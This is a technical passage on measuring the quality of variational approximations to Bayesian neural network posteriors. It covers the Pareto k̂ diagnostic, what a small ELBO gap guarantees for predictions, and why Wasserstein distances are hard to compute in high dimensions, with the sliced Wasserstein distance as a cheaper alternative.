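A larger k means a heavier tail. Below 0.5, the ratios have finite variance, and halving the error of their average takes four times as many draws. Above 0.5, the variance is infinite and the error of a plain average over S draws shrinks like S^(k−1), so halving it takes about ten times as many draws at k = 0.7 and about a thousand times as many at k = 0.9. Yao and colleagues treat q as close to the posterior when k̂ is below 0.5, as imperfect but useful between 0.5 and 0.7, and as unreliable above 0.7. For small samples, Vehtari and colleagues lower the 0.7 threshold to 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.5 for 100 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,000.

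The same number indicates whether the sampled bounds can be trusted. The CUBO is infinite when k exceeds 0.5, and Huggins and colleagues advise against relying on an estimated CUBO when k̂ is above 0.7. In the eight-schools example, k̂ was 0.88 for the original form of the model and 0.55 for the rewritten form, so only the narrower bracket of 0.8 nats is usable.

In the regression with 100 coefficients, k̂ was 0.61 after the strict stopping rule and 4.4 after the loose one, even though the ELBO appeared to have converged under the loose rule. Yao and colleagues also tried a logistic regression with increasingly correlated inputs. As the correlation rose, the mean-field approximation got worse and k̂ increased, but the held-out log predictive density improved because correlated inputs made prediction easier.

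The diagnostic measures whether q covers the posterior's tails, not how close q is to the posterior. In the averaging model, k for the best mean-field q is c/(K + c) for two or more weights, with c = 10. It falls from 0.83 at K = 2 to 0.09 at K = 100, while the ELBO gap rises from 0.59 to 3.57 nats, because q becomes too wide for the average f. k̂ also cannot detect a peak that q has no draws from, since it is computed only from draws from q. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80% of its mass on one narrow peak and 20% on another. A Gaussian fitted to either peak has a constant ratio and a k of 0.

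### Why k̂ worsens with more weights

Yao and colleagues prove that the k of a joint distribution is at least as large as the k of any single variable in it. One badly fitted weight is therefore enough to give the whole network a high k, and each added weight is another chance of a bad fit.

A second effect raises k̂ even when q is nearly right for every weight. The log ratio of a whole network is a sum over its weights, and its spread grows with the square root of their number. In the example where q makes each standard deviation 10% too small, the exact k is 0.19 however many weights there are. But with 1,000 weights the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.2, so a draw one standard deviation above the mean has a ratio 70 times the typical one, and a few draws dominate any average. Vehtari and colleagues note that importance sampling in this state is practically indistinguishable from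 a case with infinite variance, and k̂ reflects that behaviour, not the exact k. If the log ratio is treated as normal, a few thousand draws would give a k̂ of about 0.4 with 100 weights, 1.5 with 1,000 and 5 with 10,000.

Yao and colleagues think k̂ rises because the joint approximation does get worse. On a cancer data set with 7,129 features and 72 patients, a mean-field fit had a k̂ of 9.8. But a network's weights matter mostly for the predictions they produce, and k̂ can be very high even when those predictions are good. For that case, Yao and colleagues recommend a separate check that simulates data from the prior and tests whether the centre of q is biased.

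### Networks with millions of weights

In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) judged that nobody had yet successfully applied sampling-based estimates of the evidence to models with millions of parameters, such as BNNs. AIS improves on averaging over the prior, but its sampler, like HMC, typically needs gradients computed on the full dataset, and replacing these with minibatch gradients was an open problem. Grosse and colleagues used 30,000 intermediate distributions to compare their models, which for a network would take at least 30,000 passes through the training data.

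*Enhancing evidence estimation through informed probability density approximation* (2025) combines an approximate density with bridge sampling, which estimates the evidence by comparing draws from the posterior with draws from a density whose normalising constant is known. For a large network, the posterior draws take the most computation. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses the ELBO of a careful variational fit as the true log evidence of a model of human cognition, and scores its own estimates against it. Any error measured this way includes the unknown gap of that fit.

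One upper bound on the gap is available at any scale. A classifier assigns each correct label a probability of at most 1, so its log evidence is at most zero and the gap cannot exceed minus the ELBO. If a network trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST reached an ELBO of −0.1 nats per image, its gap would be at most 6,000 nats. This bound is loose, and in a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, about 4,000 of those nats could come from permutations of the hidden units, which do not change the predictions.

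## What does a small gap guarantee?

A small gap guarantees that the network's predictive probabilities are close to those of the exact posterior. Every forecast is computed from the weights, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. This principle is the data-processing inequality. Write f for the function that the network computes and y* for a new observation. Then

KL(q(y*)||p(y*|D)) ≤ KL(q(f)||p(f|D)) ≤ KL(q||posterior) = gap

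Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, prove the second inequality for q and the prior, and their argument also works for q and the posterior. The two sides are equal if every setting of the weights gives a different function, which is not true of neural networks. *Variational Implicit Processes* (2018) contains an earlier version of the result.

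### From nats to probabilities

Let A be any event, such as "the output at x = 3 exceeds 1", and write q(A) and p(A) for its probability under q and under the exact posterior. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference:

|q(A) − p(A)| ≤ √(gap/2)

At 2 nats the right-hand side reaches 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality stays below 1 at any finite gap:

|q(A) − p(A)| ≤ √(1 − e^(−gap))

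The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality uses the overlap between the two distributions, B, defined as the integral of √(q(w) p(w|D)). B is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. By Jensen's inequality, log B is at least −gap/2, a step that *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also uses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the largest error in a probability is at most 1 − B², so the error is at most √(1 − e^(−gap)). According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter for gaps up to 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter for larger gaps.

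For an event whose probability under q is known, there is a sharper version. Treat the event as a coin toss, with probability a = q(A) under q and b = p(A) under the posterior. The data-processing inequality gives

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ gap

The last column of the table applies this to a region where q puts 95% of its probability, and gives the least probability the exact posterior can put there.

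| gap (nats) | largest error, Pinsker | largest error, Bretagnolle–Huber | least posterior probability of a 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.997 | 0.004 |

The values in the last column are attainable, because multiplying q's density by one constant inside the region and another outside it produces a posterior with exactly that gap.

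*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) extends the coin-toss inequality from events to averages of any quantity between 0 and 1. The extension applies to classifiers because the predicted probability of a class is an average, over the weights, of numbers between 0 and 1. With a gap of 0.02 nats, every class probability is within 0.1 of the exact posterior's prediction at every input, including inputs far from the training data. The exact posterior's predictions may themselves be poor, as the work on cold posteriors showed.

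These bounds limit the absolute error of a probability but not its ratio to the true value. A q that misses a fraction s of the posterior mass and matches the posterior's shape elsewhere has a gap of −log(1 − s). At 0.02 nats, q can assign zero probability to an outcome that has a posterior probability of about 2%. If that outcome occurs, q's log loss is infinite, so a small gap does not guarantee a good held-out log-likelihood.

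Gaps this small are also rare. Huggins and colleagues computed the gap of the best mean-field Gaussian for a range of correlated Gaussian posteriors and found that it was above 1 nat unless the number of dimensions and the correlation were both fairly small. At 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality allows an error of up to 0.71 in the probability of an event.

### Means and variances can be arbitrarily wrong

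The bounds above apply to probabilities and other bounded quantities. Huggins and colleagues show that a posterior mean or variance can be wrong by any amount while the KL divergence stays small.

Their first example uses the Weibull distribution, which describes positive quantities and has a shape parameter k. A Weibull draw with scale 1 is E^(1/k), where E is an exponential random number with mean 1. Let the posterior have shape k and let q have shape k/2, so that draws from q are E^(2/k). Now raise every value to the power k. Posterior draws become E and draws from q become E², and k has disappeared from the problem. An invertible change of variables leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so KL(q||posterior) is 0.88 nats for every k. The means do depend on k:

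| k | posterior mean | mean under q | posterior standard deviation | error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 3.6 million | 1,900 | 1,900 |

Lowering k stretches the axis, moving large values much further than small ones. At k = 0.2, half of the posterior's mass lies below 0.16 and half of q's lies below 0.03, so both means come from rare, very large values. Swapping the two distributions lowers the divergence to 0.29 nats. q's mean is then far too small, and lowering k can make the error arbitrarily large relative to q's standard deviation.

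The second example concerns the variance. Here q is a standard Gaussian and the posterior is a Student t distribution with h degrees of freedom, which has a similar bell shape but much heavier tails. The posterior variance is h/(h − 2), which is 21 at h = 2.1 and 201 at h = 2.01. The KL divergence stays below 0.12 nats as h falls to 2, because it is an average over draws from q, which almost never land far out in the tails. At h = 2 the Student t has about 1% of its mass beyond ±10, where the Gaussian has practically none.

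A simpler case shows why a small gap limits the error in bounded predictions. Suppose the posterior matches q except that 1% of its mass sits at a distance L, where q has none. The gap is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, whatever L is. An event's probability can be wrong by at most 0.01, but the mean is wrong by 0.01L and the variance by about 0.01L². The KL divergence limits how much mass is in the wrong place, but not how far away it is. If a quantity is confined to a range of width R, its mean is wrong by at most R√(gap/2).

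Huggins and colleagues also cite a theorem that limits the error in the mean to a constant times √gap if the posterior's tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√(2 × gap), or 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats and 2 standard deviations at 2 nats. The weights of a BNN with a normal prior and a bounded likelihood meet the condition because their posterior density is at most a constant times the prior density, though that constant can be very large. Heavier tails appear when the model also infers a noise variance, or when a deep ReLU network multiplies several normal weights together.

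In regression, a small gap is therefore a stronger guarantee for a network's prediction intervals than for its predicted means and variances. The Wasserstein distance, which the next section covers, does bound the errors in means and standard deviations.

### The part of the gap that affects predictions

The bounds are worst cases, and a large gap may do no harm at all. The chain rule for KL divergences splits it exactly:

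gap = KL(q(f)||p(f|D)) + E_q[KL(q(w|f)||p(w|f))]

The first term is the error in the distribution over functions. The second is the error in how q spreads its probability over the weight settings that give the same function. The data affect the weights only through f, so given f, the posterior over those settings is the same as the prior. Neither term can be negative, which proves the data-processing inequality for f.

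We can compute both terms exactly for the linear model whose output f is the average of K weights. The table also gives the KL divergence between the two forecasts of a single new observation, and the largest error in the probability of any event about f.

| K | gap (nats) | part in f | part outside f | KL for one new observation | largest error in a probability about f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
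| 2 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 3.35 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Most of the gap is harmless at K = 2, but nearly all of it is error in f at K = 100. Given only the gap, the better of the two general bounds allows errors of 0.54, 0.95 and 0.99, which are much larger than the actual errors.

How much the error in f matters depends on what the forecast is for. In a forecast of one new observation, noise with variance 1 hides most of the error, and at K = 10 the divergence is only 0.03 nats. In a joint forecast of ten new observations, the noise partly averages out, and the divergence is 0.50 nats. The full error affects a system that uses the variance of f to decide which example to label next, as in the ship-propulsion experiment.

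Permutations of hidden units contribute only to the part of the gap outside f, so the 148 nats they can add in a 50-unit network are harmless. The linear model's gap at K = 100 is harmful even though it is only 3.57 nats.

A smaller gap can go with worse predictions. In the linear model with ten weights, Kurle and colleagues reproduce the posterior of f exactly with a mean-field q. This q has a larger gap than the q that maximises the ELBO, but none of its gap comes from error in the distribution of f. Choosing between them by the ELBO therefore selects the q with the wrong predictions.

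The size of a gap does not show what caused it. Leaving out one of two equal peaks in the posterior adds 0.69 nats to the gap, whether or not the peaks describe the same functions. If they describe different functions, some predicted probabilities can be wrong by as much as 0.5.

### Why the part in f is hard to measure

Reporting the part in f instead of the whole gap would help, and some methods target it directly. Burt and colleagues point out that replacing the ELBO's KL term with a KL divergence between distributions over functions gives a bound at least as close to the log evidence, and the remaining gap is the part in f. But *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this divergence is intractable in general, and uses an approximation.

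The divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest divergence between their distributions of function values at any finite set of inputs. Because f has a value at every input, nobody can search all such sets. One method instead averages the divergence over randomly chosen sets. Burt and colleagues tested it on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact answer is known. It overfitted to some extent, as they expected, because averaging makes the penalty too small.

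The divergence between distributions over functions can also be infinite even when their predictions are nearly the same. Burt and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian process and a network with any of the usual activation functions, although finite models can approximate Gaussian processes well. They prove the same for two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths. Someone who saw the whole function without noise could always tell which model produced it, but no user has that much information.

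### Reading a number of nats

A known gap below about 0.1 nats gives a meaningful guarantee for classification and for intervals. The guarantee weakens quickly between 0.1 and 2 nats and is practically worthless above 5 nats. A gap of 50 nats is compatible with both perfect and useless predictions, and only examining the predictions can show which they are.

An approximation that is accurate for some posterior summaries can be inaccurate for others. In the eight-schools example of Huggins and colleagues, the error in the posterior means was 0.10 for the original form of the model and 0.14 for the rewritten form, both small relative to the problem's overall scale of about 10. The error in the standard deviations was 1.1 for the original form and 0.03 for the rewritten one.

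The bounds depend on the total gap, which grows with the size of the network. Dividing it by the number of weights can mislead, because the gap per weight can shrink while the approximation gets worse. In the linear model, the gap per weight falls from 0.30 nats at K = 2 to 0.04 at K = 100, while the largest error in a probability about f rises from 0.15 to 0.50.

Small errors in many weights can also add up or cancel. Take a posterior over 1,000 independent standard normal weights, and let f be their sum. Suppose q matches the posterior except that every mean is shifted by 0.1. The gap is 0.005 nats per weight, or 5 nats in total. If all the shifts are upwards, the mean of f is wrong by 100, which is 3.2 of its standard deviations, and the probabilities of some events are wrong by 0.89. If half the shifts are upwards and half downwards, the gap is still 5 nats, but the distribution of f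 is exactly right.

Dividing the gap by the number of training examples is also misleading. A gap of 0.1 nats per image on MNIST sounds small, but the bounds apply to the total gap of 6,000 nats, and at that size they rule out nothing.

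## Why can the Wasserstein distance not be computed in high dimensions?

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It therefore depends on both how much the two densities differ and how far apart the differing regions lie, whereas the KL divergence depends only on how much they differ.

The definition uses couplings. A coupling of q and the posterior is a joint distribution over pairs (w, w′) in which w follows q and w′ follows the posterior. It works as a transport plan, because it fixes how much mass goes from each w to each w′. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

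W_p(q, posterior) = [min E‖w − w′‖^p]^(1/p)

where the minimum runs over all couplings and ‖w − w′‖ is the straight-line distance. The order p is a number, usually 1 or 2.

Suppose a single weight can only be 0, 1 or 3. Let q give these values probabilities ½, ½ and 0, and let the posterior give them ½, ¼ and ¼. The cheapest plan leaves the mass at 0 where it is and moves a quarter of the total from 1 to 3:

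W₁ = ¼ × 2 = 0.5

W₂ = √(¼ × 2²) = 1

A transport plan that draws w and w′ independently moves mass that was already in the right place, which raises these values to 1 and 1.41. KL(q||posterior) is ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats. If the third weight value were 30 instead of 3, the KL would still be 0.35 nats, but W₁ would be 7.25 and W₂ would be 14.5.

### What a small distance guarantees

Huggins and colleagues prove that if W₂ is at most ε, the vector of posterior means and the standard deviation of every weight are each wrong by at most ε. Under any coupling, the difference between the two mean vectors is the average of w − w′, so its length is at most the average length of w − w′. Under the optimal coupling, that average length is at most W₂, which gives the bound for the means. The same argument shows that the average of any function of the weights with slope at most L is wrong by at most Lε.

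In the previous section's Student t example, the ELBO gap stayed below 0.12 nats no matter how large the posterior variance became. W₂ does reflect the error. With 2.01 degrees of freedom, the posterior has a standard deviation of 14.2 and the approximation has a standard deviation of 1, so W₂ is at least 13.2.

The guarantee has limited use for neural networks. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x), the exact posterior mean is (0, 0) by symmetry, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input. An approximation that covers only one of the two mirror-image peaks gives the right predictions despite a large error in the mean. If the peaks were single points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), half the mass would have to move a distance of 2.83, and W₂ between the approximation and the exact posterior would be 2.

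Huggins and colleagues also bound the error in the predictive distribution, provided that the prediction changes by at most some constant C per unit of change in the weights. No such C exists for the two-weight network, because near w₂ = 0 its output at x = 1 changes at a rate of w₁ as w₂ changes, and w₁ can be arbitrarily large.

### Two cases with an easy answer

In one dimension, the optimal transport plan keeps mass in the same order. With n draws from each distribution, one can therefore sort both sets and pair them by rank, which takes roughly n log n steps. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) reviews distances that are faster to compute because they use this fact, averaging over random projections.

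Two Gaussians with means m and m′ and covariance matrices S and S′ have an exact formula in any dimension, which Biswas and Mackey (2021), in *Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings*, use as a benchmark:

W₂² = ‖m − m′‖² + trace[S + S′ − 2(S^½ S′ S^½)^½]

If both distributions vary independently along the same set of directions, the trace is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation along those directions.

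The linear model whose output f is the average of K weights satisfies this condition. Its posterior and the best mean-field q have the same mean. In the K − 1 directions that leave f unchanged, the posterior has standard deviation √K and q has √v, where v = K/(1 + c/K). In the remaining direction all the weights move together, and the posterior's standard deviation is √(K/(1 + c)). Therefore

W₂² = (K − 1)(√K − √v)² + (√(K/(1 + c)) − √v)²

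With c = 10 as before:

| K | gap (nats) | W₂ | W₂ after rescaling the weights to unit prior variance | W₂ between the two distributions of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 3.06 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The fourth column shows the drawback of using distances. Kurle and colleagues give each weight a prior variance of K and divide the sum by K. Giving each weight a prior variance of 1 and dividing by √K instead would leave the functions, forecasts and ELBO gap unchanged, but would shrink every distance between weights by a factor of √K. In the original units, the approximation looks much worse at K = 100 than at K = 10. After rescaling, it looks better at K = 100, although the error in f has grown. A W₂ distance between weights therefore means little unless their scale is stated, and comparing it across architectures is risky.

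Biswas and Mackey also use two lower bounds that hold when the distributions are not Gaussian. The first uses the true means and covariances in the Gaussian formula. The second treats each weight separately, which avoids large matrices but ignores correlations. In the linear model with 100 weights, the second bound is 4.20, about half the true value of 8.00.

The Gaussian formula requires the posterior's covariance matrix, which has 12.8 billion distinct entries for a layer of 160,000 weights. The formula is exact only if the posterior is Gaussian, and network posteriors generally are not. For other posteriors, the usual approach is to draw samples from both distributions and match them, which has three problems.

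### Exact draws from the posterior

Drawing from q takes a fraction of a second, but a finite HMC run gives only approximate draws from a BNN's posterior. If the run stays around one peak, the estimated Wasserstein distance is the distance from q to that peak. A q fitted to the same peak then appears nearly perfect, no matter how much of the posterior both miss.

### The cost of matching

With n draws from each distribution, an optimal transport plan pairs them one to one. Exact solvers find it in about n³ log n steps and usually store all n² distances. For 1,000 draws, that is a million distances and about 7 billion steps, which takes seconds. For 100,000 draws, the distances fill 80 gigabytes, and the solver would take about four months at a billion steps per second. In *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, Papp and Sherlock (2022)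 use exact solvers with at most 1,000 draws.

The computing time grows quickly with n but hardly at all with the number of weights, which affects only the time to compute each distance. *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute* (2021) notes that transport between two explicit lists of points takes polynomial time in any dimension.

Two theorems show that computing the distance directly from the compact formula of a mean-field q, instead of from samples, is hard in general. Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and Kuhn (2021), in *Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, prove that computing the distance between the uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on just two points is #P-hard. A polynomial-time method for a #P-hard problem could also be used to count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and few researchers believe that such a method exists. Taşkesen,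 Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard*, prove that the problem is still #P-hard when the first distribution is uniform on only the 2^K corners of the cube, so that each coordinate is an independent fair coin toss.

Suppose mass spread evenly over the corners of a hypercube must move to two points, y₁ and y₂, with a share t going to y₁. If the cost is squared distance, the saving from sending a corner to y₁ instead of y₂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the corner's coordinates. The best plan fills y₁ with the corners that save the most. Finding the t at which the saving from the last corner sent to y₁ falls to a given level therefore amounts to counting the corners whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. This is the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is to count the subsets of a list of items that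 weigh less than a given limit.

The 2022 theorem concerns extremely accurate answers, with a permitted error that shrinks like 2^(−K). For rougher answers in the two-point case, Taşkesen and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The theorems therefore rule out a general fast method for computing the exact distance from q's formula, but they do not rule out rough estimates.

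### The error from using samples

A finite set of draws approximates a distribution poorly in many dimensions. For any distribution with a density on a bounded region in d > 2 dimensions, the W₁ distance between n draws and the distribution shrinks like n^(−1/d). *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) traces the basic result to Dudley in 1968. Covering a d-dimensional region so that every point has a draw within distance r takes about (1/r)^d draws, so halving r multiplies the number of draws by 2^d, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10^30 in a hundred.

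No estimator can avoid this in general. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that every estimator has an average error of at least order (n log n)^(−1/d) for some pair of distributions on the unit cube. If the distributions differ only within k directions, a search over all k-dimensional projections achieves a rate that depends mainly on k, but they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can match it. This result does not apply to the mean-field error in the linear model, because q and the posterior differ in every direction.

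Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than d if the mass lies near a curve or a surface. This is unlikely to help much for large networks, because the data leave many directions in weight space almost unconstrained, and the posterior keeps the prior's spread in those directions. In the linear model, this applies to K − 1 of the K directions.

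The estimation error is large even when two independent sets of draws come from the same d-dimensional standard Gaussian, where the true distance is zero. In high dimensions, any two draws lie about √(2d) apart, with a standard deviation of about 1 regardless of d. With 1,000 weights, nearly all pairs are between 42 and 48 apart, so no matching can pair draws that are close together. An estimate from 1,000 draws on each side stays above 40.

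A real error is hard to detect against this background. If q is exact except that each of the 1,000 means is off by 0.1, the true W₂ is 3.16, but the typical distance between a draw from q and a draw from the posterior rises only from 44.72 to 44.83.

### Partial remedies

Papp and Sherlock remove much of this background by taking the squared distance between draws from the two distributions and subtracting the squared distance between two independent sets of draws from the same distribution. When q differs from the posterior only by a shift in the mean, the result is correct on average for any number of draws. In the example above, it would be 2,010 − 2,000 = 10, the square of 3.16.

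For other errors, Papp and Sherlock prove that the result is an upper bound on average if one distribution is so much more spread out than the other that the optimal transport plan from the wider to the narrower never moves two points further apart. They expect that this condition usually cannot be verified, but their experiments suggest that a weaker form of extra spread can be enough. Mean-field approximations may not meet even a weaker condition, since q is too narrow in some directions and too wide in others. In Papp and Sherlock's example of this mismatch, two-dimensional Gaussians with variances (1, 1) and (2, ¼) have a true squared distance of 0.42. With one draw per set, subtracting the background of the first Gaussian gives 0.25 on average, and subtracting that of the second gives −0.25. Without squaring, the difference is on average never larger than the true distance, so it is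 a lower bound for any pair of distributions.

The Sinkhorn algorithm matches the draws in time that grows like n² instead of n³. It adds a penalty, with strength λ, that favours spread-out plans over one-to-one pairings. The best plan then sends mass aᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/λ) bⱼ from draw i to draw j, where Cᵢⱼ is the transport cost. The algorithm adjusts the a's until every row of the plan has the right total, then the b's until every column does, and repeats.

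However, the penalised cost does not converge to the Wasserstein distance as n grows. With a large λ, the plan approaches independent pairing, which puts two identical Gaussians √(2d) apart. A small λ brings the cost closer to the true cost, but Biswas and Mackey note that the algorithm then becomes slower and can be unstable. The penalised cost is also easier to estimate from samples, as Papp and Sherlock point out, but it still requires draws from the posterior.

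Biswas and Mackey bound the Wasserstein distance without matching draws. The distance is a minimum over couplings, so any coupling gives an upper bound. They run two Markov chains, one for the posterior and one for q, using the same random numbers for both so that the chains tend to stay close together. The average distance between the chains is an upper bound on the true distance, and the computing time grows only linearly with the number of draws.

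One test of the coupled chains compared a 100-dimensional Gaussian with correlated variables to one with independent variables. The true W₂ is just under 4, and independent pairing gives 14.1. The coupled chains came much closer than either independent pairing or matching 1,000 draws. On two logistic regressions, with eight and ten inputs, the method ranked Laplace's approximation ahead of mean-field variational inference.

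The method needs a chain that converges to the exact posterior and moves around it freely. In a test where the posterior had two separated peaks and q covered only one, the distance in a single run alternated between about 0 and about 4, depending on whether the chains were at the same peak. If the posterior's chain had never left the peak that q covered, the estimate would have stayed near zero even though q missed the other peak. HMC on a neural network can get stuck in this way.

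### A bound from the ELBO and the CUBO

Huggins and colleagues do without posterior draws. Their bound uses the ELBO, the CUBO and the spread of q. The first step is to bound a divergence:

D₂ = log(1 + χ²) ≤ 2 (CUBO − ELBO)

where χ² is the χ²-divergence from the posterior to q. The second step converts the divergence into a distance:

W₂ ≤ 2 [E_q‖w − w₀‖⁴]^(1/4) × (e^(D₂) − 1)^(1/4)

The first factor measures the spread of q around a fixed point w₀, such as its mean. It makes the bound double when every weight doubles, whereas a divergence alone would stay the same.

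They tested this on two small models. The first is the eight-schools model, in its original and reparameterized forms, for which they treated long HMC runs as the truth. The second is a regression with two coefficients and strongly correlated inputs, for which they compared three fits.

| model and approximation | k̂ | bound on W₂ | error in means | error in standard deviations | error in covariance | largest posterior standard deviation |
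|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight schools, original form | 0.88 | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| eight schools, rewritten | 0.55 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 9.7 |
| regression, mean-field, highest ELBO | 0.92 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| regression, mean-field, lowest CUBO | 0.34 | 8.4 | below 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| regression, full covariance, highest ELBO | −0.93 | 0.39 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.1 | 0.93 |

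The covariance error is the square root of the largest error in the variance along any direction, and the last column gives the largest standard deviation along any direction.

In the eight-schools model, the bound correctly indicates that the original form is a bad match for mean-field inference. Much of the difference between the bounds for the two forms comes from the exponential, since D₂ is at most 14 in the original form and 1.6 in the rewritten one, which gives factors of about 33 and 1.4. But even the bound of 15 is about a hundred times the actual error in the means and larger than the posterior's standard deviation, so the bound alone cannot rule out a serious error.

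In the regression, the bound of 8.4 indicates a problem that the Pareto diagnostic k̂ does not detect. The mean-field q with the lowest CUBO has a k̂ of 0.34, well inside the range that Yao and colleagues treat as good. Its standard deviations are nearly right, but it ignores the strong correlation between the two coefficients, and its covariance error is 0.72 on a scale of 0.93. The low k̂ does indicate that importance ratios can correct this q, and using them reduces the covariance error to 0.11.

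The bound does not rank approximations reliably, though. The q with the highest ELBO has the smaller bound, 4.4, although its standard deviations are much worse. This q is too narrow, which makes the first factor small, and its k̂ of 0.92 means that its estimated CUBO is not trustworthy. The fourth root also makes the bound shrink slowly. The full-covariance q is almost perfect, with D₂ at most 0.006, yet its bound is still 0.39. Halving this bound would require a D₂ about sixteen times smaller.

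### Bounds for networks

In a network, the exponential of D₂ becomes very large. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent standard normal weights, with every standard deviation of q 10% too small, the true W₂ is 3.16. The χ²-divergence is about 2 × 10^12, its fourth root is about 1,200, and the spread factor is 57, so the bound is about 67,000. Pairing the draws independently gives a bound of 42.5. In Biswas and Mackey's Gaussian test, the bound was also looser than independent pairing, and its estimates became noisier as the dimension grew.

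Anyone following the procedure of Huggins and colleagues would stop before reaching that number. They advise changing the model or the variational family when k̂ exceeds 0.7, and with a few thousand draws, k̂ for these 1,000 weights would be about 1.5.

A much tighter bound is available when the shape of the posterior is known. For some distributions, including every Gaussian, there is a constant σ such that

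W₂ ≤ σ √(2 × gap)

For a Gaussian, σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. In the example with 1,000 weights, σ is 1 and the gap is 10.4 nats, which gives a bound of 4.6 on a true distance of 3.16. Niles-Weed and Rigollet use inequalities of this type to study sampling error. If the posterior instead has two equal, well-separated peaks a distance L apart, a q on one peak has a gap of 0.69 nats and a W₂ of about 0.7L, so σ must be at least 0.6L. For a network whose posterior has many peaks, σ could be very large, and variational training does not reveal its value.

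Measuring the distance between outputs instead of weights avoids several of these problems. The output at one input is a single number, so sorting the draws from each posterior gives the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, whatever the size of the network. Reordering hidden units or rescaling weights does not change this distance if the function stays the same. For W₁ in one dimension, four times as many draws are enough to halve the sampling error. The comparison still needs draws from the exact posterior, and it covers only the tested inputs.

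## What does the sliced Wasserstein distance show, and what does it miss?

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the draws from each distribution onto many random lines, solves the transport problem on each line, and averages the resulting distances. Each projection is one-dimensional, however many weights the network has, so the transport problem can be solved by sorting. Nguyen traces the idea to 2011 work in computer graphics by Julien Rabin and colleagues.

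Let θ be a direction in weight space, meaning a vector of length 1. The projection of a weight setting w onto θ is the single number θ·w = θ₁w₁ + … + θ_d w_d, where d is the number of weights. The sliced W₂ is defined by

SW₂² = average over θ of W₂²(θ·q, θ·posterior)

with every direction equally likely. To estimate it from n draws of each distribution:

1. Draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide them by the length of the resulting vector, which gives a random θ.
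2. Project all the draws onto θ, which gives two lists of n numbers.
3. Sort both lists and average the squared differences between numbers of equal rank.
4. Repeat for L directions, average the L results and take the square root.

A small table can hold an example with two draws from each distribution and two directions. The posterior draws for the two-weight network are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), one at each peak, and the draws from q are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

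| direction θ | posterior draws, projected and sorted | draws from q, projected and sorted | average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | −1.41, 1.41 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The estimate is √((0 + 2)/2) = 1. Averaging over all directions gives 0.85, and the full W₂ is 2. The distance along the first direction is 0 because that direction involves only w₁, and each weight taken separately has the same distribution in both sets. The sets differ in how the weights vary together, which shows up only along oblique directions.

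### Cost and sampling error

With L directions, d weights and n draws from each distribution, the projections take about Ldn steps and the sorting about Ln log n, as Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*. At a billion steps per second, the calculation takes under four minutes for 1,000 directions, 1,000 weights and 100,000 draws from each distribution. Matching the draws exactly would take about four months.

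The larger gain is statistical, because the error from using n draws shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension d, as Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2020) prove in *Statistical and Topological Properties of Sliced Probability Divergences*. Each projection is a one-dimensional problem, and the average error over directions cannot exceed the largest error along any one direction. If the distributions have enough finite moments, the error of the sliced W₁ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and that of the sliced W₂ at least as fast as n^(−1/4). The error of the full Wasserstein distance shrinks as n^(−1/d) in high dimensions.

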